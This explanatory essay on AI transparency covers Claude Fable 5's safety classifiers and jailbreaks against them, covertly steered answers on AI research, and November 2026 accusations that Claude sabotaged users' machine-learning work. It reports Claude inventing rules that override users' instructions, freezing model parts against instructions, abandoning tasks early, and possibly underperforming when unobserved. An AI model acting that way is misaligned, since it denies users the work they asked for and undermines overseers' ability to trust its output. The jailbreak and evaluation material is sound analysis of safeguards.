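When OpenAI announced study mode, its short summary described instructions for encouraging participation and managing "cognitive load". The leaked prompt contained a blunter instruction not to answer homework questions. A parent would learn more from that rule than from the summary. A good summary should therefore state the rules users are likely to encounter, including subjects the model avoids and any products or opinions it is instructed to favour.

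A summary depends on the judgement of the company that writes it, so researchers and journalists also need the full text. They need its history too, because the February and May edits to Grok were short-lived and a page showing only the current prompt could easily have missed both. Neumann, Pi and Singh propose a log of what changed, when, why and on whose authority. The public version could name a team instead of an employee, while an auditor could see who approved the edit. The log should include mistakes and changes reversed within hours, because the company will be most tempted to omit those.

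### When the prompt belongs to a business customer

A downstream developer's prompt deserves more secrecy than the one in Grok or ChatGPT. Suppose a furniture shop runs a sales bot on Claude. Its prompt might contain the lowest price the bot may accept, details of a coming sale, and advice on handling complaints. For a very small company, the prompt may be most of the product. Anthropic publishes its own chat prompts. Its developer documentation also includes guidance for customers on reducing prompt leaks, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026).

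The shop's customers need to know that they are talking to the shop's bot, and whether it has instructions to recommend the shop's own brand or to avoid mentioning refunds, but they don't need to know the lowest price. A few sentences beside the chat window would be enough. The full text of the instructions could stay private unless a regulator or a court needed it to investigate a complaint. The shop should be able to read anything the model's developer adds to its requests, because it can't take responsibility for a bot whose instructions it hasn't seen.

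Public bodies have a weaker claim to confidentiality than shops. The collection that Neumann, Pi and Singh analysed includes two prompts that became public after the US Department of Veterans Affairs used them. Veterans can't choose another department the way a customer who distrusts a shop's bot can choose another shop. Some governments already require AI vendors to disclose prompts to them. Where an agency uses a prompt to help make decisions about people, those people should be able to read it too.

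## Safety classifiers: the filters on Claude Fable 5

A company that doesn't trust a model to obey its system prompt can add a classifier that checks requests and can stop the main model from answering. Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers when it released a new model on 9 June 2026 in two forms with the same weights. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Claude Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure, through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on.

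Anthropic's apps passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. By default, the API blocked them and returned a reason and a category, though developers could switch on an automatic fallback. Anthropic argued in its launch post that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal. A fallback also makes each false alarm less disruptive, so the company can tolerate more of them.

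### What Anthropic published and what it kept back

The launch post named the three topics and the fallback model. It said the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

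Anthropic outlined the design of the cybersecurity filter in the system card. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, a language model. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, then added attacks generated by its own automated testers and imitations of the jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) that worried it most.

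Anthropic did not publish the training examples, the thresholds at which the filters act, or the exact boundary between the requests they allow and those they block.

Anthropic did publish test results. The launch post said that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults, had produced no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks) in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, those hours came from a public contest in which people attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with similar filters. A private contest on Fable 5 itself had received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Contestants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. The results are still encouraging, but someone who read only the launch post would reasonably assume that all 1,000 hours were spent attacking Fable 5.

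Britain's AISI made quicker progress, getting Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but they had not reliably completed a long attack when Anthropic released it. AISI cautioned that these times were not comparable with those from its tests of other models' safeguards.

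### How a threshold trades one error for another

A classifier typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the company chooses the threshold score at which the system acts. Lowering the threshold means the filter misses fewer dangerous requests but flags more harmless ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the company needs a better classifier.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these the "safety margin". According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a narrow jailbreak may unlock only requests that were probably harmless.

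As with OpenAI's monitor for Codex, most flags can be wrong when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that people start a million sessions and that one in 1,000 involves dangerous work, a base rate invented for this example. The system card reports that the cybersecurity filters flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%) of a test in which the model tries to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser. At that rate, the filters would catch 993 of the 1,000 dangerous sessions. If they flagged 4% of all sessions, which fits Anthropic's "less than 5%", there would be 40,000 flags, and 39,007 of them would be false alarms.

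The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = base rate × catch rate ÷ share of sessions flagged

Here, about one flag in 40 would be correct (0.001 × 0.993 ÷ 0.04, or about 2.5%), even though the filter would have judged 96% of all sessions correctly. If only one session in 10,000 were dangerous, about one flag in 400 would be correct.

The next table compares this threshold with two higher ones, for which the error rates are also invented.

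| Threshold | Dangerous sessions caught | Dangerous sessions missed | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 993 | 7 | 39,007 | 2.5% |
| Medium | 950 | 50 | 4,995 | 16% |
| High | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |

Moving from the medium threshold to the low one catches 43 more dangerous sessions and adds 34,012 false alarms, or about 790 for each additional session caught. That could be worthwhile if one of the 43 might have led to an attack on a hospital and a false alarm only means a somewhat weaker answer, but it would make no sense for a filter against rude jokes. To justify a threshold, a company therefore has to say how bad it thinks each kind of error is, as well as how accurate the filter is.

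The 99.3% figure probably overstates how well the filters work in real use, since the test did not measure how well they resist people trying to evade them. The filters also took an average of 27 turns to act, so the model had already done some of the work.

The 5% figure has a different weakness because it averages over all users. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch, so a biologist might have seen the fallback all day while a novelist never saw it.

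### How the filters changed after launch

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic also complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

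Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so programmers uninvolved in the dispute now get weaker answers more often.

Once Fable 5 was back, Anthropic published a long list of what it wants the cybersecurity filters to block and allow. Much of the list concerns dual-use work, which can help both attackers and defenders. One example is penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

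| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block until it can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
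| Benign | Debugging; setting up firewalls; analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

This list helps users interpret a notice. The woman who asked about securing her home network had a benign question, so if Opus 4.8 answers her, the filter has probably made a mistake. If the filter blocks a professional penetration tester, it is working as Anthropic intended, and the tester needs a different level of access.

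Anthropic has narrowed the biology filter since launch, when it covered a "sometimes comically" broad range of questions, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Over several weeks, Anthropic consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the rules that define the filter's scope, and retrained the filter on new data created from those rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should now see far fewer fallbacks. Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5.

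If the new filter is right to let those requests through, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks in the tests were unnecessary. But the figure counts all fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes, or whether the filter now misses dangerous requests more often. Anthropic says it verified that the filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate.

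Anthropic counts a false positive only when the filter acts on something outside its intended scope. A virologist's vaccine work falls within that scope, so blocking her request would not count as a false positive, though she would surely call it a false alarm.

### Whether a filter can survive publication

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle for military ciphers in 1883. The design of a good cipher can be public because its security depends on the key, a short secret that the owner can replace. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find its faults. Critics call the opposite approach "security by obscurity". A system that depends on a secret design loses much of its protection once the design leaks.

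This argument works for some facts about Fable 5's filters. Knowing that a probe and a second classifier check for cyberattacks does not get anyone past them, so Anthropic lost little by publishing that fact.

But a learned filter has no equivalent of a key. Training sets the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, and that boundary is wrong in places even the developer hasn't found. Someone with a copy of the filter, or with its scores, could search for those places in private. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it can't count on fixing every error before publication. Replacing a leaked key can take minutes, whereas Anthropic announced its retrained cybersecurity filter 18 days after the export controls.

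Withholding the details also forces attackers to experiment on the live service, where their failures leave a record. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives some evidence that this helps. By the later stages of AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, developing a universal attack set off a large number of flags. OpenAI's usage monitoring would probably have detected a real attacker doing the same, eventually leading to a ban. A banned attacker can open another account, so secrecy mostly gives the company more time.

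This kind of monitoring has a downside for everyone else. At launch, Anthropic required all traffic on models as capable as Fable 5, including traffic from business customers, to be kept for 30 days. It has since made some exceptions, but customers with confidential data need to know about the requirement before they use the model.

Attackers can also learn from event notices, as they can with a router. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had first hidden its limits on AI research because visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust". That is a fair standard for the other filters, which should still work when people know that they exist, which categories they cover and when they have acted. The company can keep the scores, thresholds and training examples confidential.

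### Distillation

The filter against distillation protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Distillation means sending a strong model many questions and training another model on its answers. Developers can legitimately do this with their own models, but a rival who does it without permission gets some of the benefit of expensive training at a much lower cost.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to the law and policy site Just Security. That is about 670 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer might well produce, so a filter that checked each account separately could easily miss the campaign.

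On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on the subject, naming those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The trade publication MeriTalk reported the agencies' claim that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described distillation as central to how the companies build models and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They did not say it had directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the companies responded to requests for comment.

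Anthropic worries that distillation could spread abilities close to Fable 5's to models without its safeguards. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more optimistic in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation. If he is right, it is important to keep the detection methods secret from the companies they target.

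A visible fallback has a drawback against distillers, who can see which answers came from the weaker model and discard them. The advisory suggests subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know.

False positives make that objection look stronger. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the others, about ten honest customers will get altered answers for every distiller. One of them might put the resulting code into a product. Anthropic's visible fallback is a better choice because an honest customer at least knows to check the answer or complain. The company can close accounts it has strong evidence against.

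### What government testers have seen

Government testers have seen far more of these filters than the public has. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Anthropic gave both institutes prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with and without protections, and detailed rules on which requests the filters should block. It also disclosed the safeguards' design and known weaknesses and gave the institutes direct access to the classifiers' scores, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

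OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access to its protections against biological misuse. The testers could also read the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and have some protections switched off to examine others separately. AISI confirmed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received "non-public tooling and safeguard details".

With this access, AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports for OpenAI, and one government finding prompted Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Anthropic says the live scores helped testers refine their attacks, which is a good reason to give scores to trusted testers and withhold them from everyone else. OpenAI notes that the access also let testers find some failures that would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find.

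More recently, Anthropic gave AISI the launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, and CAISI tested the versions from before and after the June change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers consider both versions "extraordinarily strong". The company has promised the US government early access to future models and their safeguards. It also says it will share the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently.

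The published accounts of this work mostly cover attempts to break the filters. They include no independent measurement of how often the filters block harmless work, so the public has only Anthropic's figures for that.

The dispute in June also showed that companies and governments need a way to discuss how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it adds more to what attackers can already do, works on more kinds of task, takes less effort to turn into an attack and is easier to discover. A company could publish the score without revealing the method. But a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, and Anthropic argued much the same thing about Amazon's finding, so someone outside the company should score disputed cases.

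### Error rates, appeals, categories and internals

Someone whose request triggers a filter needs a notice that names the broad category and the model that answered. Since most flags may be mistakes, the notice shouldn't imply that she did something wrong, and the company shouldn't punish her for a single flag.

She also needs a way to report the mistake. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the current version, describes two verification programmes, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which are the nearest thing to an appeal. Teams whose legitimate work is affected can apply for adjusted safeguards. That suits the penetration tester, but it is a lot of trouble for someone who wants help with her router, and a student may have no employer to vouch for him. A report button under the notice would serve both of them better. Anthropic could review a sample of the reports, use the confirmed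 mistakes to retrain the filter and publish how many it found. Attackers would use the button too, so the reply should not explain exactly what set off the filter.

Anthropic's API already tells downstream developers the category of each blocked request. These developers also need error rates for their own subject. A company building a tool for hospital laboratories learns little from an average error rate across all Fable 5 sessions. It would want to test the filter on typical questions before signing a contract, and to be told about changes such as the one in June that caused problems for programmers.

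Researchers, regulators and the public can use error rates. For each topic, a company could publish the share of sessions flagged, the share of flags in a reviewed sample that were correct, and the catch rate on a stated test. OpenAI published comparable figures for its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor. Error rates help an attacker very little, because a catch rate of 95% does not reveal which requests the classifier missed.

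The number of dangerous requests the filter misses in real use is harder to establish. If one session in 1,000 is dangerous and the filter misses 5% of those, a random sample of 100,000 unflagged sessions would contain only about five misses, and reviewers would have to read a great many private conversations to find them. Publishing results from realistic tests, with a warning that real attackers may do better, is probably the best a company can do without invading its users' privacy.

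Auditors and government testers should see the thresholds, the detailed rules and samples of flagged and unflagged requests, with names removed. They could then check whether false alarms fall mainly on certain professions or languages, and whether the company's reviewers are too quick to call a flag correct. The training data needs the most protection, since the harmful exchanges in it could help an attacker. Auditors can inspect it on the company's own machines without taking a copy.

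## Steering interventions: the hidden limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's answers about frontier model development (building the most capable new language models) without telling users. Users did get a notice when the model's filters switched them to an older model.

Anthropic disclosed the limits in a paragraph of its 319-page system card. Its examples of the restricted research were designing chips for machine learning, building systems that spread training across many machines, and building pipelines that prepare text for pretraining, a model's first and longest stage of training. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison (2026) reproduced the paragraph in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

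Some later press reports got the details wrong. Anthropic originally wrote that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model", but Futurism reported that the company had quietly moved users to less powerful models. Anthropic also listed distillation among the subjects whose safeguards users could see, but *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, included it among the targets of the hidden limits.

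### Two days in June

The writer Jonathon Ready drew attention to the paragraph, and criticism spread within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026) collected reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, including some from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical research that depends on AI.

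thezvi thought Anthropic had every right to stop others from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, even if part of the motive was commercial, but called hiding it a serious mistake.

On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement from the company's developer account explaining why the limits had been hidden. Anthropic said that making a visible safeguard robust against probing takes time, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. It also said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week.

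An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that after the change, users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers. But Lambert had asked on launch day why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to downgrade these requests, as it did for its other safety subjects, and the company announced this change a day later. A visible version was evidently feasible, even if it was cruder. Anthropic kept the approach for later models. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM*, reported that in September, Opus 5.5 was switching to the less capable Opus 5 when people asked for help with developing language models.

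### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods (prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning) but introduced them with "such as", so the list may be incomplete. Anthropic also did not say how much each method contributed.

Prompt modification is the simplest intervention. Suppose an engineer asks how to spread a training run across 10,000 chips. Before the model receives the question, the company's software could add an instruction to answer in general terms and suggest no optimisations. A published system prompt would not reveal this instruction if the software added it only to flagged requests. But the model can read the instruction, so it might repeat it to a user who asks.

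A steering vector leaves the text alone and changes the computation. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activity, which can be written as h. Steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a list of the same length, the direction, and α is a single number, the strength. The later layers then work from h′ instead of h.

A common way to find v is to compare two sets of examples. To make engineering advice vaguer, a developer could run the model on many detailed answers and many vague ones, record the activity in one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

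v = average h for vague answers − average h for detailed answers

Real layers produce thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the average is (1, 4, 2) for vague answers and (3, 1, 2) for detailed ones, then v is (−2, 3, 0). If a new question produces the activity (3, 2, 5), steering with a strength of 0.5 changes it to (2, 3.5, 5). The first two numbers, where the averages differ, move closer to the average for vague answers.

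Steering that is too weak has no visible effect, and steering that is too strong can push the model's activity so far from anything it produced in training that its text becomes incoherent. The direction can also include traits the developer didn't intend. If the vague examples were also shorter and more polite, the vector may make answers shorter and more polite.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. In a popular version, the developer takes a large table of weights W and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

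W′ = W + BA

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. B could have 10,000 rows and eight columns, and A eight rows and 10,000 columns. Together they would contain 160,000 numbers, 0.16% as many as W. A company could train B and A on examples of mediocre advice about pretraining, keep them ready on its servers, and apply them only to flagged requests. This takes more work than adding a vector, but the company can use the training examples to specify which skills to weaken and which to leave intact.

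Weakening one skill without damaging others is hard. In the revised system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of its hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what the company calls apparent distress. It says the launched version caused no increase in apparent distress compared with the unmodified model. Anthropic does not attribute the failures to a particular method in the card.

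Outsiders would have had trouble detecting these interventions. The statistical tests that catch dishonest resellers would have been little help, because the developer was steering the model in its own official service, and only on certain subjects.

### What a bad answer could tell the user

Language models give poor answers for many reasons, so a user who got one from Fable 5 in those two days would have wanted to know how likely it was that Anthropic's hidden limits had caused it.

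Assume that 5% of ordinary answers are bad and, for simplicity, that every steered answer is bad. If s is the share of a user's requests that Anthropic steers, then

share of bad answers due to steering = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × 0.05)

For an average user, s is 0.03%, so about 0.6% of her bad answers come from steering (0.0003 ÷ 0.0503). She can reasonably ignore this possibility.

But the affected traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, and all the steered requests came from them, then Anthropic steered 30% of their requests (0.03% ÷ 0.1%). Large AI developers probably send more requests than most customers, which would lower that share.

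| User | Share of requests steered | Share of bad answers due to steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average across all users | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| Affected organisation with ten times the average traffic | 3% | 38% |
| Affected organisation with average traffic | 30% | 90% |

Anthropic's figure of 0.03% was therefore reassuring for nearly everyone but badly misleading for the few people whose work the limits targeted. Those people could not tell which row of the table they were in. An engineer who thought she was in the first row might spend a week looking for a mistake in her own work.

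If only half of the steered answers are noticeably bad, rather than all of them, the last figure falls from 90% to 81%. The other half could cause more trouble, because the user would have no reason to doubt them and might build on them.

### Why a company might hide its steering

Anthropic was sincerely worried about AI research. The week before the launch, it published an essay called "When AI builds itself", which described AI doing a growing share of the company's research tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. In the system card, Anthropic said it feared speeding up other developers who would build equally dangerous systems, possibly without equivalent safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the least scrupulous developers are the most likely to ignore those terms.

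Hiding the limit has an obvious advantage against a developer like that. With no notice to show whether a reworded request has got past the limit, he has to work out whether the answer is any good, and a flaw in a pretraining pipeline may not show up until a training run has used days of expensive computing time.

However, an honest customer flagged by mistake suffers the same loss, as with secretly altered answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic expected very few false positives, but customers had only its estimate to rely on.

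Anthropic's other decisions also weaken the case for secrecy. It used visible safeguards for biology, where it feared that the model could help people make weapons. If users can see those limits, it is hard to argue that limits on chip design had to be invisible. Because Anthropic announced the hidden limits, any rival that read the card knew to check the model's answers carefully. Large laboratories have the staff and computing power to do that, but university groups and small startups often don't.

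### What hidden steering damages

The hidden limits would have made outside tests of the model less reliable. Will Brown, who leads research at the AI startup Prime Intellect, made this point in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy*, noting that a growing number of firms test frontier models for safety, performance and reliability. A firm measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research might have unknowingly tested a weakened version and reported that the model was less capable, and so less worrying, than it was.

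Hidden steering also makes one kind of misbehaviour harder to spot. One risk Anthropic assessed for Fable 5 was that the model would undermine research at other AI developers of its own accord. If a developer finds that Claude has quietly done poor work on a training pipeline, that should be an alarming discovery worth reporting. But if Anthropic may have ordered the poor work, the developer can't tell whether the model is misaligned or behaving as Anthropic intended.

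Anthropic has a stronger commercial conflict of interest here than with the other filters, because limiting rivals' research protects its lead as well as the public, whereas a filter on cyberattacks mostly protects third parties. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, described the measure as market entrenchment and found it suspicious that only this safeguard was hidden.

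Howard's and Lambert's objections don't show that Anthropic's safety reasons were false. As thezvi says, a company can have mixed reasons for refusing to help its competitors. But a rival who doesn't know that its answers are being weakened may keep paying for them, when a visible refusal would have let it take the work elsewhere.

Lambert added an update after the reversal. He praised the quick change but said it had not fully restored trust, a warning that proved fair five months later.

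### The sabotage claims of November 2026

On 24 November Pietro Schirano, who heads the startup MagicPath and once worked for Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models used for AI research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". The post drew 2.5 million views, according to *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026). Schirano had also written an add-on, DoNotSabotage, that passes AI research tasks to OpenAI's or Google's models.

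Other developers added their own stories. One, who posts as Astropulse and makes AI tools for pixel art, compared two image models. The model that Claude had helped build looked worse after 24,000 training steps than one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000. According to 虎嗅网, an audit of Claude's code found that Claude had frozen part of the model against instructions. The code also recalculated results at every step instead of storing them, and repeated one operation four to six times per step.

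Jake Kozloski, the founder of the dating company Keeper.AI, accused Claude of adding rules to ignore users' stated preferences about skin colour, and of sabotaging a model that estimated IQ. Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, called Claude's behaviour "terrible" and said it had interrupted his work on set theory. He later explained that he had meant Anthropic's safeguard against distillation, which is a different mechanism.

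Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He said the company had hidden its limits on AI research only during Fable 5's first two days, and that people were sharing screenshots of an outdated system card. Faisal described one such excerpt as unverified. Its description matches the passage Willison quoted in June, so the excerpt was probably genuine, but Anthropic had since replaced the mechanism it described.

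Arbus blamed many of the complaints on what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and then clings to them. He said this also happens outside machine learning and advised users to have Claude list its rules and delete the unnecessary ones.

Overcaution would fit Kozloski's story fairly well, since a model might invent a rule against sorting people by skin colour and apply it despite clear instructions. It fits Astropulse's story less well, since repeating an operation several times per step looks more like an ordinary programming error. Both customers have a legitimate complaint, because Claude did something other than what they asked and apparently didn't make that clear.

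### How good the evidence was

Anyone with the code can check for Astropulse's faults, such as a repeated operation, but these faults don't show intent. The comparison covered two training runs with different code, and the auditor was Gemini, a competing model. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) notes that commenters on Hacker News had seen Claude and OpenAI's Codex make equally clumsy choices on tasks that weren't well documented. Pixel art is also far from frontier language models, so a policy of hindering Anthropic's rivals would be an odd explanation.

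Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, asked Claude Code to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip. In some runs, he told it that its code would train a new model without human review. He initially reported that Claude took 42% longer in those runs and that 25% fewer of its kernels beat the versions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

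Another researcher pointed out that Du had overlooked a time limit of 1,200 seconds. A model that works for longer is more likely to run out of time, and unfinished work can look like bad work. Du then expanded the test to 36 tasks. The difference in quality shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant. Claude wrote about a quarter more code when it believed nobody would check.

The corrected result is evidence that Claude doesn't slack off when it thinks it is training a rival without supervision. It is weak evidence about whether Claude is bad at kernels in general. If Anthropic had weakened that skill for everyone, performance would have dropped equally in both groups of runs, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

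Many users treated Claude's admissions as proof. Schirano said that when he confronted Claude, it admitted to a mistake but wouldn't explain it. Drew Breunig, founder of the AI company Cmpnd, replied that interrogating a model proves nothing. He said that after a long and disappointing conversation, a model will almost always apologise, even if its original choice was good.

A confession from Claude would be weak evidence of sabotage. To use invented numbers, suppose Claude confesses 90% of the time when it has sabotaged something and 85% of the time when it hasn't, because the user is angry and the model tends to agree. If the user thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of sabotage, a confession should raise that to only 1.06%. A denial would be weak evidence too, because the model has no reliable record of why it wrote a piece of code, and if the company applied a steering vector,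 the conversation would contain no record of it.

A user could test a confession by making the same accusation about code known to be sound. If Claude confesses to that as well, the first confession was worthless as evidence. To test the main claim better, researchers could give several models the same machine-learning tasks many times, along with equally hard tasks from other fields, and have the results graded by people who don't know which model produced them. KIberblick found no independent and reproducible study of that kind.

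Anthropic's denial deserves some scepticism too. Earlier in 2026, Claude Code had worsened for about a month. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then acknowledged a series of engineering mistakes. The episode shows that bad work can have an innocent cause, but it is also a reason not to accept the company's first account of it.

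So the sabotage claims remain a suspicion. Anthropic did hide limits of this kind in June, and Claude sometimes does poor work on machine-learning projects. Arbus asked affected users to send their session numbers, which could help Anthropic investigate individual cases. An auditor with access to the same records could check whether steering had been active in those sessions, and users would have more reason to believe the auditor's answer than Anthropic's.

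### Fable 5.2's limits in training

The November dispute was more confusing because Anthropic had just introduced a new restriction. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to KIberblick's summary of the company's statements, Anthropic held back the models' progress during training in the skills that could most directly speed up AI development, such as optimising kernels and improving language model design. Both models perform at about the level of Opus 5.5 in those areas.

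Anthropic said the limit did not affect traditional machine-learning research, programming by agents or interpretability (the study of how models work internally). It also said it does not alter these abilities while the model is running. A few narrow subjects, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, still trigger a visible fallback to Opus 5. Developers using the API can get a refusal with the category "frontier_llm", and Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work may trigger this refusal.

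A limit built in during training is easier to disclose fairly than a steering intervention. It applies to every user, so researchers test the same model that customers buy. The company can't send an event notice, because it doesn't intervene in individual requests, but it can put most of what a customer needs to know in a standing notice. A customer who mainly optimises kernels can then save money by choosing Opus 5.5.

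The notice would be more useful with numbers. Kernel work is hard to separate from ordinary machine learning, and KIberblick points out that Anthropic can't rule out side effects on work that users consider ordinary. Anthropic could publish scores in both areas for versions with and without the limit, much as Moonshot did when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

Such scores would also show whether the limit works. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, examined an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 in September. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based partly on its strong performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly. This is a little hard to reconcile with the limit, because Anthropic had rated Opus 5.5's AI research abilities as only equal to or slightly better than those of Mythos 5.1. But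 an early snapshot can differ from the released model, and the contest may depend on skills that Anthropic did not restrict.

The new models also have a weakness that users could easily mistake for a deliberate limit. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on research tasks and found that it gave up without running an experiment 63% of the time. A developer whose project stalls therefore has to consider a training limit, a visible fallback, overcaution, giving up early and error, and only the fallback comes with a notice.

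### Whether the system card was enough

If Anthropic had not disclosed its hidden limits in June, outsiders might never have found them. The paragraph in the system card let critics object on the first day, and Anthropic gave in to them the next day. The standing notice informed researchers and the public well.

It did much less for customers, because few people read 319 pages before using a chatbot. In the launch post, which many more people would have seen, Anthropic described the visible filters and promised to tell users about every fallback. Anthropic also said that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. A developer whose requests Anthropic was steering would have seen no fallback and naturally assumed that this claim applied to her.

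Moving the warning to the launch post would have corrected that impression, but it wouldn't have told her which answers to distrust. A general warning can also make people doubt good answers. When a company deliberately makes a particular answer worse, the person who receives it needs an event notice. If the company can't give one without defeating the safeguard, it can refuse the request or use a different safeguard.

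It also helps if a company keeps every version of its system cards online, because anyone who comes across a screenshot can then check whether it is real and whether it is out of date. Anthropic does this with its chat prompts. It recorded the June change in the card's changelog, but replaced the original description of the limits.

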